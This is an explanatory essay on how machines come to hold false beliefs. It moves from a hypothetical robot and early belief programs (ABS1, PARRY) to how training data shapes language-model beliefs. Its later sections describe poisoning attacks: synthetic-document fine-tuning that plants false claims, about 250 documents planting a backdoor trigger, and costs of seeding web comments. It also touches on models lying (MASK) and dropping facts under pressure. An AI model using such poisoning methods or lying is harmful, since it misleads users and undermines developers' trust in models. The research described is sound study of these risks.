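# How a learning system acquires false beliefs and reasons consistently from them

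## What does it mean for a machine to reason well from a false belief?

A machine that learns from what people tell it, or from what it reads, can take in a false claim and reason from it as if it were true. Researchers have found such false beliefs in early programs that stored beliefs as sentences, in statistical learners, in language models (systems that learn to predict text) and in systems that try to work out what people want. These systems may reason faultlessly and still go wrong because they start from a false claim. Sometimes they also interpret later evidence in light of that claim, so the evidence does little to correct it.

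In a hypothetical case, a visitor tells a robot that saints cannot die. The robot has no reason to doubt the visitor, so it stores the claim with everything else it knows. Some weeks later it reads in a medieval chronicle that a certain saint "died in 1170" and that monks carried his remains to a new church in 1220. Because it believes saints cannot die, the robot looks for another sense of "died". People who enter a monastery sometimes speak of dying to the world, so the robot concludes that the man entered a monastery in 1170 and that he was still alive, and very old, when the monks carried him to the new church.

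The error is about a matter of historical record, whether a man's earthly life ended in 1170. People give the same answer whether or not they believe that saints live on in heaven, so the example is neutral on religion.

Four steps led the robot there, and it could have taken any of them differently. First, it recorded that saints cannot die, when it could have recorded only that a visitor said so, which would have stayed true whatever the chronicle contained. Second, it stored the claim as settled, with no source or degree of doubt, so it cannot distinguish the claim's standing from that of its knowledge that 1220 comes after 1170. Third, it inferred that this particular man did not die. Fourth, it interpreted new text on the assumption that the claim was true. This last step did the lasting harm, because the chronicle was probably the best evidence against the claim that the robot would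 ever meet, and the robot took it as another story about a saint who lived to a great age.

### Valid steps to a false conclusion

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true. An argument can therefore be valid even if its premises and conclusion are false. For example, if toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold travels in time, it follows that toasters travel in time.

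The robot's reasoning fits this pattern once its assumptions are on the table:

- Saints cannot die, and this man was a saint. So he did not die.
- The chronicle is accurate, and "died" there means either that his life ended or that he entered a monastery. His life did not end. So he entered a monastery.
- He was about fifty in 1170 and never died. So in 1220 he was about a hundred.

Each conclusion follows from its premises. In the middle argument, the robot had no good reason to consider only two senses of the word, but considering more would not have helped. As long as it believes the claim about saints, it will always rule out the correct sense and choose among the wrong ones.

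If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false too, but we can't tell which from logic alone. Suppose someone proves to the robot that nobody carried an old man anywhere in 1220. The robot could restore consistency by giving up the claim about saints, the accuracy of the chronicle, or its guess about the two senses of "died".

A true conclusion doesn't show that the premises are true either. The robot can also use the visitor's claim to infer that the saint was alive in 1169, which is correct. Someone who checked a few of the robot's answers might well pick ones like that. A stronger reasoner draws more false conclusions from the same false premise, but it also runs into more contradictions, which give it more chances to notice that something is wrong.

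### How a learning system comes to hold a claim

The robot stores sentences. A language model stores numbers, and no person can simply look through them for the sentence about saints.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* briefly explains how those numbers come about. A model given the words "The cat sat on the" assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In *training*, developers feed it the beginnings of a vast number of existing texts, and a procedure called gradient descent gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives the actual continuations a higher probability. A system's training signal is whatever developers adjust it to fit, such as texts, labels, demonstrations, ratings or rewards. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this first phase of training, on existing texts, puts no direct pressure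 on a model to represent the truth. It pushes the model towards plausible continuations, which are false where the texts agree on a falsehood.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into a conversational assistant. People or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a specialist skill or a false claim.

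A *prior* is the probability a learner gives a claim before it sees the next piece of evidence. It usually sums up earlier evidence, and a learner could not interpret anything without one. Before the robot opened the chronicle, its prior for "this man died in 1170" was zero. No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero, which is one reason a correct probability calculation can repeat the robot's mistake.

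*Generalisation* is how a system behaves on cases that were not in its training. The visitor never mentioned the saint in the chronicle, yet the robot applied the claim to him, as we would want it to if the claim were true. When a system applies a stored rule by logic, anyone can work out in advance which cases the claim will affect. Nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what else changes when the network learns one new thing.

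Training also makes the four steps of the example harder to separate. A network takes in a claim and stores it at the same time, by changing its parameters. The parameters normally include no record of which text changed them or how much that text should be trusted.

### What counts as a belief in a machine

For most purposes, a machine's belief can be defined as a stored or learned state that the system uses as true when it answers, infers and acts. This definition implies nothing about consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether it describes belief in the full sense. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. Representationalists look for internal representations that carry the belief, while dispositionalists define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour.

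In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel defends a version of the dispositional view. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and infer as someone who believes it typically would, whatever the underlying mechanism. His account also includes dispositions to conscious experience. Since nobody knows how to settle whether machines have any, he proposes the term "belief\*" for the same pattern without the conscious part. A language model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, relies on it when other questions require it, rarely denies it or claims not to know it, draws the obvious consequences, and maintains it unless it meets contrary evidence.

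In his example of a false belief\*, someone moves the pills while a nursing robot is away. The robot tells others that the pills are in the old drawer and goes there when they are due. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them. This false belief is ordinary and correctable, because seeing the empty drawer is enough to end it. A robot that was certain that nobody can move pills would look into the same drawer and begin to doubt its camera.

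Others doubt that language models believe anything at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. In the journal version, he argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. It may contain the information that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes it. On his view, a system can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can in general revise them in light of evidence from that world.

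Shanahan's argument is strongest against a model that only predicts text. He grants that talk of belief becomes more apt once the model is part of a larger system with tools, visual input or a body. The robot with the chronicle would probably meet his standard for having beliefs, because being unable to revise one belief does not take away its general ability to learn from what it sees.

The comparison with an encyclopedia looks too simple even for models trained only on text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier could then predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The model had formed a representation of a board that no one had described to it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude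 from such evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers to some questions about a case predict its answers to others. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. From one group of answers they inferred a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the actual answers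 correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this amounts to real belief, but their results show that attributing beliefs to a model can be useful, at least in yes-or-no problems like theirs, and a false belief would predict its decisions as well as a true one.

Stability is the weaker point. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with models about five elementary facts, using pressure and general scepticism instead of evidence. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Some of the February 2026 models resisted tactics that had worked on their October 2025 predecessors, but even they did not hold to the facts in every conversation. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts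 were not core beliefs for the models under the conditions they tested, which is a narrower claim than that the models have no beliefs. The models gave up truths without being shown any evidence against them, which is the opposite of the robot's defect of keeping a false belief despite good evidence.

It seems best, then, to attribute beliefs claim by claim. Schwitzgebel takes a similar view, asking only that an attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which people can use to discuss what a model treats as true without first settling whether it has a mind.

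### Lies, random errors and wrong goals

A machine can produce a false statement without holding a false belief, and the remedies differ.

Suppose a pilgrim asks the robot whether the saint died in 1170, and it answers no. The robot is mistaken but honest, because it believes its answer. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a formal study of lying, defines a lie as asserting something while believing its opposite, whether or not the statement is true. A speaker who sincerely asserts a false belief is only mistaken. By this definition, the robot would be lying if it told the pilgrim, correctly, that the saint died in 1170.

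Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact several times in a neutral way and count a consistent answer as its belief. Then they ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as inaccurate. Training for honesty only brings statements closer to beliefs. It would leave the robot's false belief unchanged, and at best the robot would report it more faithfully.

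If asked the same question a hundred times, the robot will give the same wrong answer, whereas a system that is guessing will vary its answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of language models into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They found that the share due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute how much such figures show, because a perfectly coherent model may also vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both cases and asked each one 20 times. Leading models held on average the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 is complete consistency. The questions had clear answers by design, so the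 result does not establish how consistent models are on harder questions.

It is also uncertain how many of a model's wrong answers come from false beliefs. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesized that when a common model gets a general knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a falsehood. This was a working assumption for the study, and it concerned older models.

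A wrong goal is hard to tell from a false belief, because both produce consistent behaviour. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), defines belief and desire through each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A single action therefore can't show whether the belief or the desire is at fault. If the robot takes a wheelchair to the saint's shrine, it may want to help the old and believe that the saint is alive, or it may know that he is dead and have the goal of delivering wheelchairs to shrines. Hägele and colleagues describe bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but a firmly held false belief would also increase the bias they measure. One way to separate the cases is to correct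 the belief. Once it accepts that the saint is dead, a robot that wants to help the old will take the wheelchair somewhere else.

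## What happened when early programs believed what people told them?

By the end of the 1960s, some programs learned from conversation, and programmers had to decide whom a program should trust. A program whose only information is what people type into it can't check its first informant against anything, so it has to accept some of what it is told before it has grounds to doubt anyone.

### A program that scored its informants

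*Dialogues Between Humans and an Artificial Belief System* (Colby and Smith, 1969) described ABS1, a program that took in information from people, answered their questions, and worked out how credible the information and the people were. It started with no data. Informants typed in statements and rules that one thing implies another, and the program stored these by informant. To answer a question, it worked backwards through the rules, looking for one whose conclusion would settle the question and then for stored statements that met the rule's condition.

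The saint from the medieval chronicle shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an informant types that saints never die and that a certain man was a saint. Someone then asks whether the man is still alive. The program has no statement about that, but it has a rule that would settle it, so it checks whether the man was a saint, finds that he was, and answers yes. The search and the inference are both correct, given what the informant typed. A longer chain of rules would carry the same mistake to questions the informant had never thought about.

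ABS1 had a defence that the robot with the chronicle lacked. It kept track of who had told it what, and gave a credibility to each claim and each informant. Two things counted towards a claim's credibility: its foundation, which is the support that other beliefs give it, and its consistency with what the program already believed. (Later programs also recorded the reasons for each belief, which helps when one of them has to go.)

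Both measures compare a claim with other beliefs, so the earliest beliefs matter a great deal. Colby and Smith began with a highly believed source, whose statements the program accepted with high credibility and without examination, and then exposed the program to conversations with other people. Suppose the first, trusted informant had supplied the rule about saints, and a second informant then typed that this saint died in 1170. The second claim is true, but it would do badly on consistency because it conflicts with a belief of high credibility, and the person who made it might look less reliable. Enough later informants could perhaps outweigh the first, but the number needed depends on how much credibility the programmers chose to give the first informant at the start.

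### Reading events through an ideology

The psychologist Robert Abelson had already tried to put a whole political outlook into a program. He and J. Douglas Carroll published an account of their simulation of individual belief systems in 1965. According to Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog on digital media, Abelson's system believed that Russia controlled Cuba's subversion of Latin America, a common view during the Cold War. It also held that Stevenson had run for President and, absurdly, that Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate in 1964, believed in socialism. A reader can use outside knowledge to judge these beliefs, but a program that has only the list can at best detect that one item conflicts with the others.

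Jaime Carbonell's program POLITICS, from the late 1970s, interpreted short reports of political events as an American conservative or an American liberal might, depending on which ideology Carbonell had supplied. Given the same report and using the same way of reasoning, the program could reach different conclusions under each ideology about what a government was trying to do and what it should do next. Carbonell represented an ideology largely as an ordering of goals, so the disagreement came from what each side wanted as well as what it believed. Someone who saw only the two interpretations would have trouble separating the effects of goals from those of beliefs, for the same reason that a single action can't show whether a belief or a desire is at fault.

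### A program that looked for malice

Colby, a psychiatrist, next built a program designed to hold false beliefs. In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) presented a simulated patient, later known as PARRY, whom a psychiatrist could interview by teletype. They defined paranoia by its delusions of malevolence, false beliefs that other people intend to harm the believer. They admitted that "false" was awkward here, because in practice a delusion is a belief that its holder accepts but outside judges reject.

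The patient is a single man of 28 who works in a post office and bets on horses. A few months ago he quarrelled with a bookmaker who hadn't paid him, and beat the man up. Afterwards it occurred to him that bookmakers pay the underworld for protection and that this one might have him killed. In the strong version of the program, he also believes the Mafia spy on him and want to frame him. Some of these delusions explain others, so he can answer when an interviewer asks why the Mafia would bother with him.

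PARRY searched every remark for hidden hostility before doing anything else, which people don't do in ordinary conversation. It scanned each sentence first for a suggestion that the patient was mentally ill, then for any mention of the Mafia, then for topics the patient was sensitive about, such as his looks or family, and then for words associated with the Mafia, such as "police" or "bets". It considered treating the sentence as an ordinary question only if it found none of these and no comment on the relationship between patient and interviewer. Even then, it gave a suspicious or hostile reply if fear or anger was high.

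What it found changed three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. Fear and anger ran from 0 to 20. A threat of physical harm raised fear, and an insult or an attempt at control raised anger, by the rule

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

where r is a fraction that depends on the provocation. A given insult therefore always closes the same share of the gap to the maximum. If r is 0.3, an insult takes anger from 0 to 6, but from 10 only to 13. After each exchange, anger normally fell by 1 and fear by 0.3.

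Mistrust rose whenever fear or anger did, and Colby and colleagues called it a "sticky" variable because it fell by only 0.05 per exchange. It also had a floor, which rose with every provocation. The formula for mistrust stays within its scale if each provocation closes half as large a share of the gap to the maximum for mistrust as it does for fear or anger, and a tenth as large a share for the floor. On that reading, the insult that raised anger from 0 to 6 would raise mistrust from 0 to 3 and its floor from 0 to 0.6. Six harmless exchanges would bring anger back to 0, but mistrust would need 48 to reach its new floor and could fall no lower during that interview. Frightening or angering the patient would therefore leave him more distrustful at the end of the interview than at the beginning.

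The numbers then affected how the program interpreted the next remark. Some words could refer to the Mafia or to something innocent, and PARRY took them in the sinister sense only when mistrust was above a certain threshold. Compliments lowered fear and anger when mistrust was low or moderate, but above that level they raised anger, because the program treated them as attempts to pacify the patient. So after one bad remark early on, an interviewer's friendliness could make things worse. As in the robot's fourth step, the program interpreted new evidence on the assumption that the old belief was true. Each hostile reading raised mistrust, which made the next hostile reading more likely.

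In one of the published interviews, the patient's fear and mistrust are already high when he says he would rather not discuss the Mafia. The interviewer replies that this is fine, and the patient concludes that the interviewer is "in with the others". In another, a doctor suggests that the patient may be paranoid. The patient takes this as a plan to keep him in hospital, then predicts electric shocks. When the doctor assures him that nobody will do that, he ends the conversation.

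The second and third of these replies follow fairly naturally from what the patient believes. The first is partly due to the program's poor grasp of English. It looked for key words, and when it recognised none, it fell back on its suspicions. Colby and colleagues acknowledged that this was convenient, since a paranoid person also tends to seize on a word and ignore its context. Of 25 psychiatrists who interviewed the program informally, 23 judged it paranoid and the other two thought the patient had brain damage.

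PARRY did less reasoning than readers might assume. It chose most of its replies from prepared lists, and where it had no specific answer to a question about the Mafia, it gave the next delusion in the sequence. Colby and his colleagues wanted to add a store of beliefs that the program could draw inferences from, and a later version had one. The 1971 program is better evidence about interpretation than about inference. It shows that a few simple rules are enough to make a program treat harmless remarks as support for a suspicion.

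The weak version of the program helps separate the suspicion from the delusion. It had no set of beliefs about a Mafia plot, and its fear and anger rose more slowly than the strong version's. Colby and colleagues asked both versions the same opening questions, and for some time the answers were identical. When the interviewer asked whether the patient was connected with the Mafia, the strong version said that the Mafia knew him, then brought up the spying and the false evidence. The weak version talked about racketeers in general. It was still wary and evasive, though, so removing the false belief about the Mafia didn't remove the habit of looking for threats.

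In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) then tested whether experts could tell the program from a person. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and the program by teletype, without knowing that one was a program. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Computer scientists who took the same test gave 32 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

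Both results are what guessing would produce, though with only 41 answers the psychiatrists' true success rate could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. The judges also worked from transcripts, so they couldn't ask questions designed to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf said their program would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews themselves. Even a pass would not have shown that human paranoia works the way the program did. The 1971 paper had already warned that a successful imitation would not justify any particular assumption in the model.

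PARRY has a more basic limit as an example of how a machine acquires false beliefs, because its designers wrote the delusions in. They said that the model did not explain how a mind becomes paranoid. Nobody told the program about the Mafia, and it did not infer the plot from anything it encountered. It began every interview from the same starting conditions, and an interviewer could raise or lower its fear but could not talk it out of the belief.

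### Believe first, check later

According to the computer scientist Antoni Diller, artificial intelligence researchers then neglected for decades the question of how a program should acquire beliefs from what people tell it. *Testimony* (Diller, 2011) notes that the early work by Abelson and Carroll and by Colby and Smith "was not developed". Diller blamed a philosophical tradition that treats the senses as the source of all knowledge. He argued that most of what anyone knows comes from other people, and that the same would be true of a machine living among people.

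*A Model of Assertion Evaluation* (Diller, 2002) gives the example of an android that looks after a frail old person at home. A man comes to the door, says he is from the water company, and tells the android that there will be no water from midnight until noon the next day. If the android believes him, it should store water for drinking, washing and cooking. If burglars have recently been posing as water company staff, it should perhaps ask for identification first. But it can know about the burglars only because it believed a newspaper or the television, so being careful about testimony depends on having accepted other testimony.

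Philosophers had proposed general principles for believing what people say. In 1764 Thomas Reid described a principle of credulity, a natural "disposition to confide in the veracity of others". H. H. Price, in *Belief* (1969), considered the proposition that what people say is true more often than not. He also suggested treating it as a policy of believing what others tell you until you have reason to doubt it. The difference matters for a program. The proposition could be false, for instance in a town full of liars, but the policy can be worth following even for someone unsure whether most testimony is true, if they would otherwise learn almost nothing.

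In *Designing Androids*, Diller objects that Price's policy treats every assertion alike, whether it is a stranger's answer about the time or an article in a learned journal. He keeps the policy as what he calls the acquisition rule, but makes it defeasible, meaning that other rules can override it. The android checks each assertion against an ordered list of conditions for rejecting it, and believes the assertion if none applies. Diller's sample list has twelve conditions, including that the speaker is an actor on stage, that the speaker is known to be unreliable, and that the assertion is out of the ordinary. Rejecting an assertion means only that the android doesn't add it to its beliefs, not that it believes the opposite.

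Diller accepted that these rules would sometimes let in false statements and reject true ones. People hear and read hundreds of statements a day and have to decide immediately whether to believe most of them, so the test has to be crude. A rule against believing strange things rejects stories of alien abduction, but in a story told by John Locke, it also made the King of Siam refuse to believe a Dutch diplomat who said that lakes in his country froze hard enough to walk on. According to Diller, some people died in the 1987 fire at King's Cross Underground station because they would not let a warning change their plans. He suggested that an android with such a rule should make an exception when disbelief might be fatal.

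The eleventh condition on the list bears most directly on false beliefs, because it rejects any assertion that plainly contradicts existing knowledge. Diller illustrates it with an amateur Egyptologist who has read in all the standard works that the pharaoh Akhenaten reigned from 1352 to 1336 BC. He goes to a lecture by David Rohl, who puts the reign more than three centuries later, and immediately rejects Rohl's dates. The rule favors whichever belief came first, regardless of which is better supported. Its result seems sensible here, but if the man had heard and believed Rohl first, the same rule would have him reject the standard works, one after another. It doesn't count the assertions it has rejected, whereas ABS1's credibility scores at least made it possible for later testimony to add up.

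The rule would not have protected the robot from its false belief either. Once the robot believed that saints cannot die, under the rule it would have rejected the chronicle's statement that one had. The robot instead found another meaning for "died", but the false belief survives in both cases. The best chance to stop it was at the visitor's first remark, but the rule would have helped only if the robot found "saints cannot die" out of the ordinary, and a machine that has never heard of saints might not.

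To deal with errors of this sort, Diller adds a second stage in which the android, when it has time, thoroughly investigates a few of the claims it has accepted or rejected. Most of us accept that a prion causes mad cow disease, but a scientist working on the disease would want to examine the evidence. A person may also re-examine a belief after noticing that it conflicts with another, or after failing to defend it in an argument. In Diller's later version, the android can set a claim aside for investigation on first hearing it, if the claim is important and the android can't readily accept or reject it.

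This seems the right way for a machine with limited time to divide its work, but it makes some false beliefs hard to correct. A claim can look unimportant when it arrives and become important years later as a premise for another conclusion. And if the android rejects a conflicting claim on arrival and forgets it, it may never notice a conflict that might have prompted a check.

The same difficulty affects Diller's proposal for improving the rules themselves. An android that finds it is accepting too many falsehoods should add conditions for rejection, and one that is rejecting too many truths should add exceptions. If a speaker it considers unreliable repeatedly turns out to be right, it should revise its opinion of him. To do any of this, it needs to know which of its past decisions were mistakes. In Diller's example, the android learns that it has misjudged a man called Jones when sources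 it already considers reliable confirm what he said. If it were wrong about those sources too, their agreement with Jones could make its judgement of him worse.

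## How does a false statement in training data become something a model believes?

Diller's android makes a decision about each assertion it hears, but a language model in training does not. Every text in the training data changes the model's parameters a little, whether the text is true or false, and any belief that forms is the result of many such changes together.

### What prediction rewards

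Training lowers a model's *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

Suppose some texts say that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, and others say that they can't. Let q be the share of texts that make the false claim. If the model gives the claim a probability of p, its average loss on the deciding word is

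−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. So if seven texts in ten make the false claim, the model that fits them best gives it a probability of 0.7, whatever astronauts can actually see. If someone then asks about the Great Wall and the model gives its most probable answer, it will give the false one every time, even though three texts in ten had it right.

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Their test, TruthfulQA, is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, perhaps because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the misconceptions in it. The result applies to GPT-3 and its contemporaries, which came before today's conversational assistants.

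Frequency alone doesn't explain which statements a model comes to believe, though. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In its main experiments, each problem appears twice in the training data, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would prefer neither.

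The proposed explanation is that truth is often easier to compress. Minimising the loss amounts to finding a short code for the training data. If the right answers all follow one rule, a model can learn the rule and predict them all, but it has to memorise errors that follow no rule one at a time. This gives the truth no advantage over a falsehood that is equally regular. When the wrong answers in the main experiments followed a coherent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Models did favour the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule determine whether a model prefers the truth to it.

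A model is more likely to adopt a false rule in a subject where few texts mention the cases that would contradict it. The rule "saints cannot die" is coherent and short, and it makes a prediction about every saint, but a model trained on ordinary text would be unlikely to adopt it because books about saints are full of dates of death.

### Repetition in different words

A model usually needs to train on a claim many times before it can use that claim. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked individual facts during pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses existing texts. Each time the model trains on a fact, it assigns that fact a slightly higher probability, then gradually forgets it while training on other things.

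The forgetting follows a power law, so it is fast at first and then slows. Suppose that 100 training steps after encountering a fact, a model keeps half of what it gained, and that every fourfold increase in steps halves the remainder. It would keep a quarter after 400 steps and an eighth after 1,600. If a fact comes up every 100 steps, the model can build on what is left from last time, but it mostly forgets a fact that comes up only once. The study offers this as an explanation of why language models do badly on facts that few texts mention.

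Repeating the same words is a poor way to prevent forgetting, since the study also found that models forget faster when their training data contains duplicates. Varying the text helps. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which small models learned invented biographies, with each fact appearing 1,000 times in varied text. As long as the biographies contained no more than about 1.8 bits of information per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly and could produce the facts when asked. A thousand appearances is not many compared with a well-known fact. The paper notes that a model might see the capital of the United States a million times in a single pass through a large crawl of the web.

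In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of variety in the training documents from the effect of quantity. They used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), further training on many machine-written documents written as if a chosen claim were true. One of their false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. With the least variety, the documents were all paraphrases of one description.

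Training on varied documents instead of only paraphrases made little difference when the model was asked about the claim directly, but a large difference to whether it applied the claim elsewhere, for instance when estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens. A model that has read only paraphrases can repeat a claim without connecting it to much else. News reports, textbooks and recipes that all assume the claim also show what follows from it.

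If a claim appears on only one web page, such as the claim that saints cannot die, a model will probably not retain it, whether it is true or false. The training loss depends on how many pieces of text repeat a claim, regardless of how many people had independent evidence for it. If a thousand writers retell one visitor's claim in their own words, the model is trained on a thousand texts that all rely on one person's word. ABS1, by contrast, stored its statements by informant. Developers of language models remove duplicates from their training data, but that works best on exact copies. Retellings in new words are more likely to remain, and models also learn best from that kind of repetition.

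### How much false text it takes

Slocum and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model usually began answering in line with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.

The number of documents needed depended on how plausible the claim was. By 10,000 documents, the model readily accepted that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, or that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Absurd claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, needed more distinct documents. For the plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well as training once on a large one. For one of the absurd claims, replacing 40,000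 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones reduced the share of answers that agreed with it from 80 to 50 per cent. The probability the model gave a claim before this training predicted fairly well how strongly it would believe the claim afterwards, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures across 24 claims.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models while varying the share of false text. The models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases when a tenth of the text was false, and in 27 to 33 per cent when half was. At most of the levels tested, another 25 to 35 per cent of answers were ambiguous, so the models were not correct in all the other cases. The models also adopted some claims more easily than others after the same amount of exposure.

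A model's answer tended to change suddenly. When all the training text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel. This is consistent with the finding that each encounter raises a fact's probability gradually. If the probability of a false answer rises steadily from 10 to 60 per cent while that of the true answer falls from 90 to 40, the most probable answer changes only once, when the two probabilities cross. Someone who looked only at the answers would see no change for a long time and then an abrupt reversal.

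The belief can also depend on the form of the question. In one example, a model correctly answered "puck" before it was trained on false text. Afterwards it answered "ball", both to a direct question and in true-or-false form. When asked for a bare yes or no, or for a reply in a fixed data format, the model often failed to follow the format. A test that used only one of those two formats could easily have missed the change.

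Both experiments started with trained models. An attacker who wants to influence a model from the beginning has to plant text among billions of other documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that, for one type of attack, the number of planted documents needed stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The models in the study had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

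But those documents planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, which is probably easier than planting a false belief. An attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so no other document teaches the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about cakes or gravity has to compete with every document that states or assumes the truth. We therefore can't assume that 250 documents would be enough to plant a false belief, though the result does show that planted text needn't make up any particular share of the training data to have an effect.

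The closest evidence on false beliefs comes from medicine. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues reported that replacing a very small fraction of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. Its scores on standard medical tests barely changed, so developers relying on those tests would not have noticed the change in its behavior.

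*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a simple way to get text into a training set: posting comments on web pages that developers later collect. It estimated that a planted comment has a 0.13 per cent chance of surviving every stage of collection and filtering. An attacker would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final data, which automated commenting could do. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false beliefs began to appear at 2,000 documents, and getting that many in would require posting on about 1.5 million pages. That figure is probably too low, because those researchers mixed their documents with only an equal number of ordinary web pages, and a comment is usually much shorter than 500 tokens.

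### Does it matter who makes the claim?

The loss formula has no term for reliability, but a model might still learn to discount some sources, as people discount a bad newspaper, if doing so helped it predict other texts. An encyclopedia article, unlike most anonymous rants, helps predict what many other documents say.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples defined the strings. Each definition contained one of two tags, also random strings, which served as invented sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the second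 never did.

In a second stage, the model saw new definitions without any questions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. All the new definitions were correct. When the researchers asked about the new strings, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models of about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones.

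One variation shows that a model can learn a falsehood because it comes with a usually reliable tag. In 5 per cent of cases, the researchers put the usually reliable tag on a false definition and the usually unreliable tag on a true one. The model relied more on these false definitions than on the true ones, even though the training questions about those strings supported the truth.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes the model so that learning a definition with the reliable tag also shifts its answers to related questions. They measured the direction in which each training example would change the parameters. The directions for definitions and their related questions were more similar when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. They don't regard this as a complete explanation. When one test asked directly whom a string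 stood for, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They also acknowledge that all their data was artificial.

Slocum and colleagues found almost no such effect in more natural documents. They rewrote their 40,000 documents to include real, well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or no names or affiliations. The model took up the false claims equally well in each case. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim plainly mattered much more than how realistic they were. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but one of those tests used technical language, and the rewritten documents were often more generic.

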